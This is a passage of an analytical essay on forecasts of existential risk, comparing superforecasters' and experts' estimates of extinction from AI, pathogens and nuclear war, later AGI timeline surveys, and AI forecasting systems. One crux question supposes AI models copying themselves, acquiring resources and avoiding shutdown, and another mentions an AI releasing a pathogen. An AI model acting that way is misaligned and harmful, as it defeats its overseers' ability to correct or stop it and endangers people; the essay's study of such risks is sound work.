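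In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median risk of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of experts gave 0.24%. These numbers are not necessarily the most reliable. The experts' figure comes from five people. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

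### The medians

In these questions, extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive. The first row below shows the overall medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
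| Natural and engineered pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |
| Asteroids and other causes outside human control | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 1 |

The first row covers all the experts, and the others cover only specialists in each risk. AI has the widest gap of any single cause in percentage points. The ratio is much larger for pathogens, but only seven biology experts answered that question. The organisers asked it in separate surveys instead of the main tournament, in case discussing ways to kill everyone might help someone do it.

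Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least 10% of all people within five years, at 20%, while superforecasters put it at 9%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe, at 4%, and pathogens slightly less likely, at 1.8%. They still considered AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

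Dividing the AI extinction figures by the catastrophe figures shows roughly where the groups disagree. Superforecasters implied an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, and experts implied 25%. These figures are close, so most of the disagreement is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

The relative gap was also smaller for later dates. For extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the domain experts' was 0.02%, a factor of 200. The factor was 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100.

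An experiment on the public is a reason for caution about all such small probabilities. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, which was between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. The organisers then showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million. When the organisers took the rarest events off the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Perhaps they meant only "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind. The effect on superforecasters and experts would probably be smaller, because superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and many experts had settled views beforehand. But the public's answer fell by a factor of 600,000, and even a tiny fraction of that effect would be larger than the gap between superforecasters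 and experts.

### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the median probability given to extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The superforecasters also moved away from the experts' view, which isn't what you would expect if each side had partly persuaded the other.

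Some of the change may have had causes other than persuasion. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the later median may describe a different set of people. Karger thinks the dropouts would not have changed their minds much, but he mentions that news about AI safety during those months could have reassured the experts. He puts little weight on the apparent convergence, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

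They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Several participants blamed the format for how little people's views changed. The debate took place in an online comment thread among a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some excellent and others childish. The institute later tried a longer, more structured debate with a smaller group, but that hardly changed anyone's views either.

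### Base rates against mechanisms?

Superforecasters may have given low numbers because nothing like these catastrophes has happened before, and experts may have given high ones because they could describe how one might happen. The last row of the table offers some support for this, since asteroid impacts have a long record and the two groups agreed almost exactly on their risk. But this agreement only shows that the groups can agree when they have a good base rate, not how either group makes forecasts without one.

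The forecasters' written reasons fit this interpretation less well. For the chance that a natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, Williams found that most teams started from a base rate, usually 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which comes to between 21% and 24% over the 78 years to 2100. The teams then discussed mechanisms that lower the risk (vaccines and antibiotics) and raise it (air travel and ageing populations). The final medians were below the base rate. These mixed teams were doing roughly what Kahneman and Tversky recommended, but without estimating how far to move from the base rate.

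For biological weapons, the teams disagreed about what to count. Some wanted to count only successful attacks, others wanted to include attempts, and most counted events that would have satisfied the question's exact wording. That approach gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions, which doesn't help forecasters choose between a probability of one in a hundred and one in a million.

The arguments about AI also don't divide neatly into mechanisms and base rates. Hadshar's summary of the case for low risk consists largely of mechanisms: killing people in very remote places would be hard and pointless, humans would defend themselves, and AI might improve security as well as weaken it. The case for high risk included an argument from track records, that AI had recently progressed faster than people predicted. These are summaries of what teams wrote, so they don't show how much weight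 any one person gave each argument.

If superforecasters gave low figures mainly because they doubted that AGI would come, asking them to assume it should close much of the gap with the experts. In a later survey, the organisers asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so doubt about AGI explains only a small part of the difference. Superforecasters could still be relying on a base rate, since no earlier technology has wiped out humanity.

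The groups' forecasts of AI progress were also fairly close. Superforecasters expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, to arrive in 2060, and experts expected it in 2046. The groups disagreed much more about its effects. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2–3%.

On biological risks, the two groups gave similar estimates for specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and attacks with biological weapons, but their extinction estimates differed by a factor of 84. If the experts' extinction estimate was higher because they understood the mechanisms better, I would expect their estimates for those routes to be higher too. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ones, or that the experts may have had in mind a route the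 questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. AI making the other two risks worse could also explain the pattern. Knowledge of AI mechanisms alone wouldn't explain it.

Who took part probably matters too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that study existential risk. But the most worried experts may have been too busy to join. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real, which would have made those who did slightly more worried than superforecasters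 as a whole.

Choosing different experts could easily have given a different median. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. That might mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

The two groups also differed over whose opinion counted as evidence. In one exchange that Karger describes, an expert based a forecast on a book in which Toby Ord, who also analysed the collider reports, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. A superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and no reason to change the forecast. Forecasters who think the other side's number is uninformative shouldn't change their own on learning it, whatever they believe about base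 rates or mechanisms.

### Pooling 0.38% and 3%

With equal weights, the linear pool of the two groups' figures for AI extinction by 2100 is 1.69%, and the logarithmic pool is 1.07%. The difference is modest because the groups disagree less about 2100 than about 2030. Their 2030 figures differ by a factor of 200, and the linear pool is about 0.01%, roughly seven times the logarithmic pool of 0.0014%.

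Suppose a government is considering a costly safety measure that is worthwhile only if the risk by 2100 is above 1.5%. It would adopt the measure under the linear pool but not under the logarithmic one. Changing the weights could reverse either decision, since the pooled risk reaches 1.5% when the experts have 43% of the weight in the linear pool or 66% in the logarithmic pool. An official who trusts the superforecasters slightly more than the experts could therefore still support the measure, but only by using the linear pool.

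That official should prefer the linear pool only if they believe, as in the collider debate, that one side is roughly right and the other badly wrong, rather than that both have made errors that partly cancel. The failure to converge seems to me to favour the first view, because the participants had heard each other's arguments, so a lack of shared information can't explain much of their remaining disagreement. The experiment on the public favours the second view, because it suggests that people mean very different things by small numbers, and such errors are more likely to multiply the odds than to add to the probability.

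Extremising would be hard to defend here, because raising the logarithmic pool's odds to the power of 1.5 gives 0.11%, well below either group's estimate.

Karger objects to assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since both groups' forecasts could be too high or too low. He advises working through a decision with each figure separately. If the answer is the same, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. Clancy studies whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the risk that it helps someone cause a biological catastrophe. He treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for that risk, while warning that they may be wrong. His conclusion depends heavily on which group's figures he uses. The answer is therefore uncertain, and an average would hide that uncertainty, which is the most useful thing a decision-maker can learn from the tournament in this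 case.

### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, counting each date for a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

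The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The medians may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but not better than the trend rule. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so this was an easy test for simple rules.

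AI surprised the forecasters most. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI models on competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and understanding long texts.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
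| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results aren't independent, because unexpectedly fast progress in AI caused all of them. If they count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts by roughly 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios, which would be right only if the results were independent, gives about 65 to 1.

Someone who began with equal weights on the two groups and applied that ratio would put 71% of the weight on the experts, which raises the linear pool for AI extinction from 1.69% to 2.25%. But this assumes that the group that was less wrong about mathematics tests is also more likely to be right about extinction.

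The results on climate technology are a reason to doubt that. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Offsetting errors like these may partly explain why the two groups tied overall.

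The institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their forecasts of the various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. With at most 169 people and 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a weak correlation. A strong one was unlikely because the people most and least worried about AI had made similar short-run forecasts, so neither group could be much more accurate than the other.

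Some questions that resolve in 2030 should separate the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds should shift towards the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, they should shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

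## The AI risk disagreement after the tournament

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after the 2022 tournament, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and closer supervision. In April and May 2023, it asked 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 to find questions whose answers would change their minds. In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would shift their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

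The sceptical half of the participants were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The "concerned" half were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

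The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, participants had a video call with someone from the other side. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%, still about 170 times higher. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments can't explain much of even this small change.

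Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

### What an answer would be worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change somebody's estimate for 2100. Participants spent about ten minutes each on the 33 most promising, and about an hour each on four questions that the organisers developed more carefully.

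One of the four was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yael (a pseudonym), from the concerned group, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%. Yael gave a "yes" a 31.5% chance and would then raise the risk to 30.5%. The two possible estimates have to average out to the present one, so after a "no" the risk must be

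(22.9% − 0.315 × 30.5%) / 0.685 = 19.4%.

To value the question, we need a measure of how far an answer moves Yael. For a move from probability q to probability p, Rosenberg and colleagues' figures correspond to

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Yael's expected information gain from the METR question, using natural logarithms, is 0.315 × D(30.5%, 22.9%) + 0.685 × D(19.4%, 22.9%), or 0.0073. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would give a gain of 0.54, so the METR question is expected to supply about 1.4% of the information Yael lacks.

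The same numbers show whether an answer would bring two people closer together. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.20% and would move to 0.22% after a "yes" and 0.196% after a "no". The gap between Blake and Yael is now 22.7 percentage points, and it would be 30.3 points after a "yes" and 19.2 after a "no". Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's probabilities of a "yes" with a logarithmic pool, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

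0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

one point less than before. On the researchers' own scale, which also takes account of the gap in log odds, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement. Blake and Yael were the median pair on this question, and no other question did more to bring the median pair together.

Even this small gain depends on whose probabilities you use. The expected gap is still 22.7 points under Yael's probabilities, because nobody can coherently expect new evidence to lower their own estimate on average. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate tenfold after a "yes", to 1%, but gave that answer only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group lowering its estimate a little after a "no".

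Other answers would push people further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. Riley, who was concerned, would go from 30% to 15% after a "yes" and to 33.8% after a "no". The estimate of Claire, a sceptic, wouldn't change. Since both thought "no" much more likely, the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33.

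For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Several popular topics, including whether US economic growth would average more than 4% and whether the government would require testing of AI systems, had no value for the median member of either group. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10%, but neither group expected to become much more worried if it happened.

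The values are low partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it above 1%. Conditional forecasts may also be unreliable. The concerned group's median risk if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030 was 37% in their ten-minute forecasts, but 17% when they spent an hour on a version of the same question. The second figure is lower than their estimate without any disasters.

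### Base rates on both sides

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to general views about evidence. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and thought that base rates were little help with something so new.

But each side used both kinds of reasoning. As a base rate, the concerned group cited how often large animals on most continents died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The sceptics often used a mechanism argument, that many things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Some of the concerned group replied that many things would have to go right to avoid one. If there are five independent steps and each has a 50% chance, the sceptics' version gives about a 3% chance of catastrophe and the concerned group's version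 gives about 97%. The estimate therefore depends far more on which outcome is treated as the default than on the probability of any one step.

Readers had the same dispute in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. One suggested that the concerned side needs long arguments because it predicts a break with the historical record. Another answered that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against an argument. This reply assumes that skill at forecasting short-run political questions carries over to judging arguments about AI.

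The two groups were much closer on whether AI would eventually do great harm. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, would occur within the next thousand years. By 2100, the figures were 7.6% and 35%. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. However, the sceptics' median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, and forecasts of speed are easier to check.

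### Superforecasters move towards the experts

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since mid-2025. In one question, panellists rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is the technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

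The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the same people about nine months apart. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rating of AI's importance rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap. Months of debate had never had this effect, so new evidence about AI is a more likely cause than the other side's arguments. But the scale doesn't measure danger, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

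The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

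These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't makes them later. The experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 50%) of AGI by 2050. They gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 on the same condition, so the unconditional probability reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. Superforecasters now expect AGI three years earlier than experts do, though the definitions of advanced AI and AGI differ.

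### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts, and his own, with about 18 months of events. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months.

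The table lists some of the forecasts he scored, along with the panel's spring 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | Median superforecaster, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
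| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

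The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math problems. In 2000, a foundation offered a million dollars for solving each one. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. One surprise doesn't refute a 5% forecast, since one in 20 such events should happen, but the forecast is harder to excuse when it belongs to a series that were nearly all too low.

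Todd's record was better on some other questions. He predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. His forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high.

### Why the forecasts were too low

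Forecasters may have relied on base rates from slower technologies. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration argued that development and adoption usually take longer than people expect, and this is often true. But such base rates can mislead, as an example from mathematics shows. At the rate Davidson used for notable conjectures, 1 in 170 a year, the six Millennium problems still open at the start of 2026 would have had about a 3.5% chance of yielding at least one solution that year. A forecast of 5% is a modest upward adjustment. However, that rate describes human mathematicians, so it is little evidence of what a new kind of problem-solver would do.

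Todd gives a different reason for his own errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. The panel's median forecasts of the time horizon fit this explanation well, though the panellists may not have reasoned this way. To get from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.5 hours at the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, the rate METR had measured for 2019 to early 2025. If it doubled every four months, it would reach more than six hours by the end of December.

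He also says that he misread logarithmic growth. If a benchmark score doubles from 2% to 4%, an equally large improvement would take a score of 10% to about 20%, not 12%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years, while someone who adds two points every six months expects 10%. The doubling must slow as the score nears 100%, so this mistake matters most while scores are low.

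Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because the forecasts aren't independent. If n errors all have a correlation of r with one another, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. Twenty errors with a correlation of 0.5 count as only about two, and two independent errors point in the same direction half the time. One unexpected improvement in AI training could have made forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue all too low. This defence is weaker when the errors continue year after year, because forecasters can allow for earlier surprises.

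### Whether there is an anomaly

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, but he reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers those experts some support. It covers a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through an AI newsletter and social media, who forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a set of machine-learning research tasks. They were too high on the software test SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%), and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%) and on the combined revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion).

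These forecasters were unusual, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines after 2030 did about equally well, so a belief in fast progress probably doesn't explain their success. Perhaps they all knew the benchmarks and their recent trends better than most superforecasters did.

Forecasters haven't always erred in the same direction about AI, either. An earlier analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters on Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computation and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

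Todd's method may also overstate the bias. He was writing in October 2026, and many of the forecasts were for the end of that year. A forecast that is too low can be proven wrong as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline, so an early count of misses will include too large a share of underestimates. The misses on FrontierMath and the Millennium problems were far too large for this to explain, but it may explain some of the closer ones.

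The case for an anomaly also depends on how well forecasting works elsewhere. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved contracts on four prediction markets, covering twelve domains and periods from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the market probabilities implied, even for early forecasts made with little information. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in October that the study had appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and that some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

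Market prices can be well calibrated across a million contracts and still give bad forecasts about AI. If 1% of the contracts were about AI and their prices were 20 percentage points too low on average, the error over the whole set would be 0.2 points. Calibration also doesn't require much knowledge, since always giving the correct base rate is enough. The study is good evidence that pooled human judgement is usually unbiased on questions traded on markets, but it can't show how far to trust a forecast for 2100.

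### Whether a trend is a base rate

People who extrapolate a trend often say they are taking the outside view, although a trend line isn't a frequency counted in a reference class. They leave out the causes of progress but assume those causes will keep operating as before.

Extrapolation is harder when two trends fit the data, as they did in early 2025. Choosing the faster one required a view of its cause, such as the arrival of reasoning models. That choice is a mechanism argument, even if the result looks like a line on a graph. Todd's 2025 essay also made a mechanism argument. He identified four drivers of progress, including more computation when a model answers and better software for running AI agents, and argued that all four would keep working through 2028. So far they have, and that argument has held up better than many of the numbers he gave with it.

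You can get a true base rate from trends by counting how often similar trends lasted another year. The trend rule that the tournament's forecasters failed to beat comes a little closer to this, because it applied one method to many quantities.

### AI forecasters

AI systems could in principle avoid habits that mislead people. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that the best models still fell short of top human forecasters. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark, which compares the two. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often require judgement about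 one-off events.

The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts for it in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their performance to newer questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' objection that this frozen baseline and the many data-heavy questions favour AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges the problem with the baseline. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), professionals and bots answered some of the same new questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the professionals were still ahead of individual bots as of May 2026. By November, Alexander wrote that specialised AI systems equalled or beat top humans on ordinary questions.

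AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. Alexander says that the best of both have done so every year, and he attributes the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem to both. This is unsurprising if the AI systems learn from the same history and start from the same base rates as people. Averaging their forecasts with those of superforecasters would therefore do little to correct the bias, however accurate both are on elections or prices.

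AI forecasters could still help find cruxes, because they could estimate the risk under thousands of possible answers, far more than 22 people could in eight weeks. But about a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.
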